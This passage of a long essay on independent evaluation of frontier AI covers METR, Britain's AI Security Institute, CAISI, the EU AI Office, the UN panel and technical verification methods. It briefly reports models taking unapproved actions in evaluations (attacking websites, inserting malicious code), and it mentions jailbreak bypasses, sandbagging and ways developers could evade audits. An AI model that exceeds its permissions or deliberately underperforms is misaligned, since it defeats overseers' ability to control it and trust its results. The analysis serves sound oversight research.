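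The second reason is serious, because a report that helped every developer accelerate could increase the danger it described. But the public has to take Anthropic's word that it justified the redactions. McCandlish said that this work was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it, so the narrower redaction rule in METR's October agreement may work better. That will depend partly on whether Anthropic places the causes of its acceleration in a protected category. A second evaluator, not chosen by Anthropic, could read the unredacted version and state publicly whether the redactions were justified.

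### More access than before, on the companies' terms

The defence of embedded evaluation is that every earlier arrangement gave outsiders less access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes a time when METR had only informal trials with developers and no formal commitments on access. By October 2025, METR was reviewing a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models and could compare redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR later reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it did not assess whether the company had been right to leave some evidence out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

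Access then grew quickly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recounts that between March and June 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. By October, it had six people at Anthropic with permission to publish without approval. No law required Anthropic to grant this access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security firm, called it the best news he had seen all week.

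In the same article, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents and to leave other things unexamined. More money would not quickly solve this. According to Business Standard, Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite successful fundraising.

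Gyges makes the more basic objection that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot dismiss or replace them. Even under Illinois' audit law, METR would depend on the developer to choose it.

The critics and defenders agree on more than their tone suggests. METR's work has given the public facts it would not otherwise have, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard any capture here looks weak rather than strong. Gyges fears that politicians will mistake these agreements for real oversight and see no need to require any. The agreements could then leave the public worse off, even if every evaluator had reported honestly.

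## The record of government and United Nations bodies on AI

Since 2023, several governments have set up publicly funded AI evaluators, which do not depend on developers' fees or private donors. Public funding frees them from pressure by those funders, but it does not give them the power to make companies grant access, and it ties each evaluator to a state with its own interests. Britain, which has the best-funded of these bodies, learned in September 2026 how much its access to new models depended on the US government.

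### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers set its budget and could close it. Developers can't threaten a government-funded evaluator like this with the loss of a fee. Reporter, a Greek news site, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and says the government allotted it £240 million in 2025. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

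The institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top technical talent to government for lower salaries than companies pay. Some of these staff came from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. A public employer cannot easily avoid hiring from developers, since most people who understand frontier models learned about them there.

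The British government also wants things from developers that have nothing to do with safety. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. A similar agreement with OpenAI followed in July and covered possible investment in British computing infrastructure. Nobody has shown that either agreement made a test less rigorous, but a government has a conflict of interest when it seeks investment from a company whose models its own staff evaluate.

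The institute tests models before release only because developers let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would take new legislation. It has still found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

The institute publishes some of its results. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network and their hardest test of hacking ability. On 1 December 2026 they announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, without human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and that the models ran without their usual safeguards, so a real attack would probably be harder. The institute nevertheless called its results a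 lower bound on what the models can do.

This is only moderate evidence of independence, because OpenAI may dislike headlines about hacking but may welcome an official statement that its models solved a test nobody expected them to solve. An announcement in August 2026 is better evidence. According to Reporter, the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code.

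The government's influence over publication is harder to see. In late November the institute warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. The letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to release it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A prime minister less interested in the subject could have kept it private.

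### How Britain lost early access and got it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 only for approved partners, which did not include the British institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

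Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. The report came out while Burnham was in New York for the UN General Assembly, where he was proposing a leading role for his institute in AI safety. Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

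It is unclear when the White House made its request, so the request may or may not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report. Bloomberg had earlier reported that the company gave the institute no explanation.

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that Washington had dropped the request. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed this, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. But the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any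 outcome", according to a report carried by NDTV Profit.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Washington restored access after 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's report. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at 40 days from its launch to the news of the reversal.

### Why Washington wanted to go first

According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official told Politico that the request was meant to let the White House examine new models and secure American systems against them before partner countries received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so if the official's account is right, either American testers had examined that model first or the policy had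 exceptions.

The security argument is a serious one. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous in the weeks before anyone has repaired them, and it could leak from any laboratory that holds it, so each additional one adds risk. Hackers had already tried to reach METR's internal data that spring. A review with a fixed deadline would have dealt with this danger, but the request reportedly had no fixed end date and lasted until American testers had finished. Washington has a means of controlling the models because the companies are American, but that does not make an ally's tests any less safe.

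This was capture by a home state, and it worked entirely through access. Washington decided which models the institute could evaluate and when, but nobody asked the institute to change a finding. Stigler's theory does not explain the episode well, because the developers gained nothing obvious from it. They had to either shut out an evaluator they had worked with for years or displease the White House.

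The request had no apparent legal force, but the companies had good reason to take it seriously. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had begun with an export-control order from the US Commerce Department. Tucker and colleagues, who research AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, stress that the government imposed and lifted the suspension at its own discretion, without any statutory process. After that order, the companies would probably comply with a request from the same government.

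An institute that has lost its access once might go easier on American models to avoid losing it again. The Zero Energy results, published seven weeks after the reversal, show no obvious sign of this, though outsiders can't tell what the institute left out. An international body would be in a weaker position than the British institute. Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, and it still needed weeks of lobbying and the king's help to regain access. Most states in a global inspectorate would have much less to offer Washington, and some would be its rivals.

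### The American centre

The Biden administration founded the United States' own evaluator as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and rewrote its mandate. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports that CAISI assesses American and "adversary" AI systems, concentrates on national security risks, and is also supposed to enhance American innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Before the change, *Wired* reported that managers were encouraging staff to work on "America First" projects.

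An evaluator with this mandate has a reason to be lenient with American models and harsh with Chinese ones. In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented the study as a contest between American and adversary AI.

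The numbers may well be right. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone who doubts the numbers can repeat the test, and a gap of that size would be hard to produce by accident. But the US government, which wants to sell American AI abroad, chose what to compare and what to announce. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust the centre's claims about an American model whose weights are secret.

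Developers give the centre access to those secret models voluntarily, as they do with the British institute. In May 2026 the centre announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that the centre is independent of the industry, because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, but she acknowledges that its security tests may be rigorous.

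That month *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering forming a group of executives and officials to work out how the government could examine models before release. Hatheway objects that the companies under review would then help to design the review. If a government wants its developers to win and also asks them to design their own oversight, both the companies and the state would capture that oversight, and no rival power would object from inside the process. A foreign government might object from outside, but without seeing the models.

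### What EU law can demand

The EU AI Office can require developers to provide information and model access that the British and American institutes can only request. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the office, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its testing and safeguards. It then asks for documents and information. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself. For this it can require access through the programming interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

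Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. The Act also sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms and can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Panel members must be independent of every AI developer and may not take instructions from anyone. Each must make a public declaration of interests, whereas IPCC declarations are confidential. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must meet the same standard of independence.

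These are good rules, but they shrink an already small pool of candidates. The AI Office also pays for outside technical help, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million over three years. One of its contractors, METR, also works inside Anthropic by invitation, so the EU could end up relying on people whose other work depends on the goodwill of the companies it is investigating.

The Commission started cautiously by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, a much weaker step than evaluating a model against its developer's wishes. Such an evaluation would show whether a public body with a legal right of access obtains different findings from one that needs the developer's invitation.

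EU law also has a gap, which the Mythos 5.1 episode illustrates. The Act mostly covers models that a company places on the European market. If a developer offers its most capable model only to American organisations, or uses it only for its own research, the Commission's powers probably do not reach it. If the US government forbade a developer to hand over a model that was on sale in Europe, the developer would have to break either US or EU rules.

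### Who shaped the code of practice

The EU's code of practice tells developers how they can show that they comply with the AI Act, so anyone who influences its wording also influences what the AI Office will later check. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024 to July 2025, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak. The third draft, published that March, had moved some harms, such as large-scale illegal discrimination, from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. Bloomberg reported in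 April that the US mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the draft.

This evidence shows that developers had privileged access and that some of the text changed in their favor, but not that the access caused the changes. The experts also needed to talk to developers, who know best which tests are practical. The industry did not get everything it wanted, either. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

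Under the final code, developers of the riskiest models should bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. Because there are so few evaluators, the second exception may apply often. The developer conducts the search, so the AI Office will need to check how thorough it was.

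### Joint tests by national institutes

National institutes have worked together since November 2024, when nine countries and the EU launched a network in San Francisco. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Singapore and Kenya. In December 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In their first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led work on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, testing its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make up answers when it was supposed to draw on a given text. A second exercise tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Teams wrote or translated thousands of prompts to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in the other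 languages. A third exercise, in 2025, examined AI agents. The Singaporean institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the part on hacking.

The main purpose was to find out whether teams in different countries could get comparable results from the same test. That is useful groundwork for repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

But the network has had easier access to models than an inspectorate would. Meta, Mistral and Google had published the weights of the models used in the first two exercises, so the institutes could download them without asking the developers for access. The third exercise included some closed models, but it was still a trial of methods and did not check any company's claims about its conduct.

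If the network tested only open models, it would learn about a new hacking ability months after a developer first had it. The British AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a company or its home state would find it hard to shut the network out, because neither can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

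### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed forty experts, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Like the IPCC, the panel reviews research and does not carry out inspections.

The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, which is meant to free them from their governments. In July 2026, days after the panel released its preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues argued that it had not shown how it protected that independence. The report lists its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It does not state how much each gave, whether they gave money or help in kind, or what conditions they attached. It also does not include declarations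 of the members' interests. The panel's secretariat is part of the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish summaries of its meetings and explain how it weighs evidence and chooses priorities. They also want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, and pooled funding, so that nobody can link one government's donation to a particular piece of work. Virginia Dignum, one of the five authors, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the critique disclosed that it had received Omidyar money.

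Their sharpest criticism is that the panel relied heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and organisations close to them, even though it had warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. A company could influence the panel without meeting any of its members, by publishing only its favourable results. Like the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, it could do this by hiding evidence, without forging any.

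The panel can hardly avoid developers' own evidence altogether, since it has no laboratory and developers hold most of the data. But it could state who produced each important number and whether anyone else had repeated the measurement. Readers would then see how much of the evidence comes from companies' own reports, and a government that wanted stronger evidence would know which tests to fund.

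The critique also faults the panel for hiding its disagreements. The panel's job includes documenting where experts differ, but its preliminary report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues suspect that the report's emphasis on catastrophic risks from frontier AI reflects the research interests of the panel's best-known members, and complain that it pays much less attention to inequality and the harms of existing systems. Other experts would defend that emphasis. Without a published method, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel judged these risks to be the most important or had more members who study them.

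### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Any inspectorate that covered the frontier would need the consent of both the United States and China. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

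Bessent came closer to discussing verification on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could be a useful start, because inspectors from two countries would first have to agree on what counts as a good test. But a government can explain how it tests models without letting anyone check that it does. The incident channel has a similar limit, since each side would learn only what the other chose to report.

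Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the two governments did not put this in any written statement. A verifier would therefore have no agreed wording to check against, and the evidence would be inside two military command systems that neither country is likely to open.

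Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two sides had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, still within their trade talks. Keeping AI there has the advantage that the negotiators already meet regularly, but either government could then trade away a promise about AI for a concession on tariffs.

Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would include a principle that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and he has offered his institute's expertise to other countries. The offer would give smaller states access to skilled evaluators they could not afford themselves. The evaluators would still depend on American companies to share their models voluntarily, with the US government's permission. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any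 form of globalist regulation".

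## Engineering studies of checking AI systems without trust

When a government institute or a private evaluator checks an AI system, the public has to trust the people who did the checking. Engineers are working on checks that require less trust because a rival government or a suspicious company could repeat the calculation and compare the results. An evaluator under pressure can soften the wording of a report, but gains nothing by changing a number that other parties will also compute.

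Checks that don't depend on trust could protect an international body against pressure from developers and states. They work best on factual claims about computing, such as which data a company used to train a model. Most exist only as designs or small prototypes.

### What each level of access lets a verifier conclude

With black-box access, a verifier can send a model requests and read its answers. The verifier can prove that the model has a dangerous ability by getting it to produce, for example, one working cyberattack. Failed requests don't prove that the model lacks the ability, because a cleverer request might have succeeded or a filter might have blocked the answer. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors switch the filters off even in the most basic audit. The verifier also can't be fully sure from queries alone that the model it is testing is the one the company uses.

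White-box access includes the model's weights, so a verifier can retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities it does not normally show, or examine its internals for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Grey-box access covers only some of those internals. Even with the full weights of one model, a verifier learns nothing about another model that the company has not disclosed.

The verifier needs records of a company's training and computing. If the company's chips could have done far more work than the records account for, it may have trained something in secret. Staff can explain whether people followed the written procedures, for example whether the safety meeting took place before the release. Their evidence is often the most revealing but also the hardest to repeat. A second team can rerun a calculation exactly, but an employee's answers may change if her manager has told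 her what to say since the first interview.

### Four levels of assurance

In a January 2026 paper led by the research institute AVERI, Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels, four grades of audit that combine these kinds of access. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
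| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models' weights; training data; any process or relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion; compromised chips |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced visits; samples of chips to take apart | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

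At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it had followed its release procedure. At level 3, she could say that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. Level 4 would give what Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" confirmation, which the United States and China could rely on even if each expected the other to cheat. This level would need several audit teams that shared no equipment or suppliers, and rewards for whistle-blowers who revealed unaccounted computing power.

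METR's team at Anthropic probably comes closest to level 2. It also meets one condition of level 3, funding from outside the company, but it has no authority to examine whatever it likes.

Technology is a bigger obstacle than price, because METR's recent donations would easily cover a few audits at the upper levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They marked both dates as uncertain.

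### Recomputing parts of a training run

A developer might claim that it trained a model only on approved data. A verifier could repeat the whole training run to check, but that would cost as much as the original. Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that the verifier repeat a random sample instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which they recirculated in June 2025, describe what this would require. The basic scheme has five steps:

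1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals. It also keeps everything needed to get from one copy to the next, including the data, code, settings and random numbers. The stretch between two copies is a segment.
2. The developer gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of every segment's records. A hash is a short string that a standard formula produces from a file. The slightest change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The developer has now committed itself to one account of the training without revealing it.
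3. Only then does the verifier pick segments at random. If the developer worries that the choice is not really random, each side can commit to a secret number, and the two numbers together decide.
4. The developer loads the chosen records into a machine that both sides trust, and the machine confirms that they match the fingerprints.
5. The machine repeats the training from the start of each segment and compares the result with the copy saved at the end. The verifier learns only whether they match.

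If a fraction p of the segments are false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 1% of segments are false and the verifier checks 300. Each check has a 1% chance of finding a false segment, so the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of catching the developer. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) applies the same formula to records of a model's answers and points out that the result depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the total number of records.

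Detecting large frauds therefore takes little computing. If a run has 10,000 segments, 300 checks take 3% of the original computing. Cutting the run into 100,000 shorter segments reduces that to 0.3%, but the developer must store ten times as many copies of the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that is about 200 petabytes instead of 20.

Small frauds are harder to detect. If one segment in a thousand is false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. If a single segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. A developer that briefly trained its model on something forbidden, such as instructions for making a pathogen, would probably not be caught.

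### What the sample would miss

A developer could still have lied even if every segment passes. It could have secretly trained a model on forbidden data, then begun the official record with that model's weights. The trusted machine would still reproduce each official segment. To prevent this, Shavit and others would require training to start from random weights that the verifier can generate itself. More elaborate forgeries may be possible, and Scher and Thiergart concede that it may be impossible to show that only the given record could have produced the final model.

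The verifier also has to confirm that the model in the record is the one the company uses. A matching fingerprint would show this, but only if someone the verifier trusts takes it from the model in use.

A developer may also leave some training out of its records. If the verifier knows which chips the developer has, it can check for this by adding up the declared work and comparing it with what the chips could have done. However, chips often repeat some operations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that officially takes 10^25 operations but really takes one and a half times as many. A developer could hide secret work in that gap unless the verifier knew how much repetition to expect.

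None of this helps with undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips from the factory to searching for hidden buildings, because a developer can spread training across many small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce limits on computing, covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary processors or the graphics cards in home computers. It also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, though a government that refused to let inspectors count its chips would defeat even the best tracking system.

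### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation relies on two machines getting the same result when they run the same computation, but AI chips often seem not to. They round every number they calculate, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. The differences grow over billions of additions.

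The usual remedy is to accept results that are close enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a scheme for customers who pay a company to adapt a model for them. The customer recomputes blocks of the work and accepts small numerical differences. The blocks are independent, so many machines can check them at once. But a dishonest developer can exploit any tolerance, for instance by hiding stolen data in the small variations the verifier ignores.

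Cankaya tried to check a model's answers without having to allow for small numerical differences. Identical hardware and software almost always gave identical results, so the differences were predictable. A verifier who knew the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the developer had divided the work between chips, and how many requests each chip handled at once could reproduce an answer bit for bit. Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it predicted 71 million intermediate numbers without error.

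Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for international limits on AI. Scher and Thiergart also worked there when they wrote their report. Cankaya has released the program's code, so anyone who distrusts a safety finding from such a group can run the program beside a real chip and compare the numbers. This makes Cankaya's opinions much less of a concern than METR's donors are.

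The method may also require little computing power. Cankaya considers a daily check of 3,200 random exchanges with a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. If a company misreported 0.1% of its records, this check would have a 96% chance of catching it. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three large server processors, or about 275 for a heavier check of 32,000 much longer exchanges. Imitating the chips' rounding would probably raise both figures at least tenfold, to about 30 and 2,750. These are estimates, and an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead of imitating AI chips at around 10,000 times. Cankaya imitates only the rounding, not the whole chip, which may explain some of the difference.

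Developers could instead use software that always adds in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, did this in 2025, and its software ran about 20% slower, according to Cankaya. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a much smaller slowdown with its V4 model. Cankaya's program does not yet cover other makers' chips or the design of most frontier models, in which each request uses only part of the network. It also does not yet cover training, so an exact match remains a goal for the training example.

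### Sealed chips and mathematical proofs

The scheme also relies on a machine that both sides trust. The developer fears that its model will leak through the machine, and the verifier fears that the developer has rigged the machine.

One option is a secure enclave, a protected area inside a chip, which could let a verifier test a secret model without seeing its weights and without the developer seeing the test questions. The verifier and the developer agree on a program and send the enclave their data in encrypted form. The chip runs the program without showing the data to anyone, including the chip's owner, and signs the result to confirm that it ran the agreed program. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial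 use.

An enclave is most vulnerable to someone who can open the computer, and in AI verification that person usually works for the developer. In October 2025, researchers at American universities showed that a device costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves when attached to a server's memory. With those keys, the researchers could forge the confirmation that Nvidia's protected chips rely on. Chip makers generally do not promise that their enclaves will withstand such physical attacks. A verifier could add cameras and tamper-evident seals, but it would then have to trust whoever watched the cameras.

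With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then proves mathematically that a model with those weights produced a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without relying on a trusted machine, and it reveals nothing else about the model. This is close to ideal for neutrality, because inspectors from Kenya and China would run the same check without needing the developer's goodwill.

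Such proofs are slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, when the pass itself normally takes about a second. Training is even harder to prove. Another team needed about 15 minutes for each step of training an image model with 10 million parameters, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger. A proof is therefore plausible for an occasional important answer, but not yet for a frontier training run. A proof also cannot show that the developer ran nothing else.

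### What nuclear inspectors learnt about building the box

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector can tell whether an object is a real nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would also reveal how to build one. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. From 2007, Britain and Norway jointly developed one that tested for weapons-grade plutonium.

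The two sides found it hard to agree on who should build the device for checking warheads. One built by the host country might show green for an empty box, and one built by the inspectors might secretly record the measurements. The two sides can instead make several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The host keeps the device that has been near a warhead. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a detector around a 1970s processor of the type used in early home computers. The chip is simple enough to examine, and its makers could hardly have planned to cheat at an inspection decades later.

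In 2014, Glaser and two colleagues had already proposed a method that never measures the secret. The host secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. Where a real warhead would add 300 counts, for example, the host loads 700 to reach 1,000. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees 1,000 on every detector and learns nothing about its shape. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the object and which to use on a warhead known to be real, so a host that loaded false counts would probably be caught. A 2016 test with metal cubes worked, but no treaty has yet relied on such a device to authenticate a warhead.

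An AI verifier could use the same red and green light. A sealed machine might report only whether a model scored below an agreed limit on a secret test, which would be a strict form of managed access. But inspectors often learn what to ask next from an unexpected answer, and a green light gives them no details to follow up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using AI auditors that could investigate such details inside the machine and have their memory wiped afterwards, though someone would first have to show that these auditors were reliable.

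AI chips are also far too complicated for the old-processor method to work on them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique can rule out sabotage of a chip by a highly capable opponent. The paper therefore presents a design for a device that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor.

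The proposed device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and take a fingerprint of all the traffic. The verifier would receive only the fingerprints, through an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which is little more than a piece of glass, would send the developer a copy of the same light, so the developer could check that nothing else was being sent to the verifier. The verifier could later demand the traffic behind any fingerprint, and a separate secure facility would examine it. The device would also use random numbers that both sides had helped to choose to rewrite technical details of each message that could carry a hidden signal.

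Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has reported building one. The system would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a known data centre, but it would not directly prevent the work, and it could do nothing about unknown data centres.

### Six layers, three of them human

Because each of these methods has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines them. Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote it with four colleagues, including Brundage, after interviews with 18 experts. It is a working paper from July 2025 that had not been through peer review. They propose six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle catch a violation by itself:

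| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the work they do | Known designs are breakable, and replacing chips is expensive |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted machines rerun some of the declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
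| Whistle-blowers | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The technical layers would be expensive to build. Baker and his colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so they see more promise in devices that inspectors can attach to existing chips, though inspectors might need millions of them. The taps and sensors are also not fully independent, because both need trusted machines to analyse what they collect. A flaw in those machines could defeat both layers at once.

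The human layers are the only ones that states could use soon. Training a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might disclose what they know. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Baker and his colleagues propose regular meetings between employees and inspectors, so that employers could not easily silence their staff. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees would probably also want legal protection. The number of potential witnesses may fall as AI systems take over engineering work.

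Relying on intelligence agencies raises the problem that damaged UNSCOM. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. That would work only while each wanted to expose the other.

### How soon the methods could be ready

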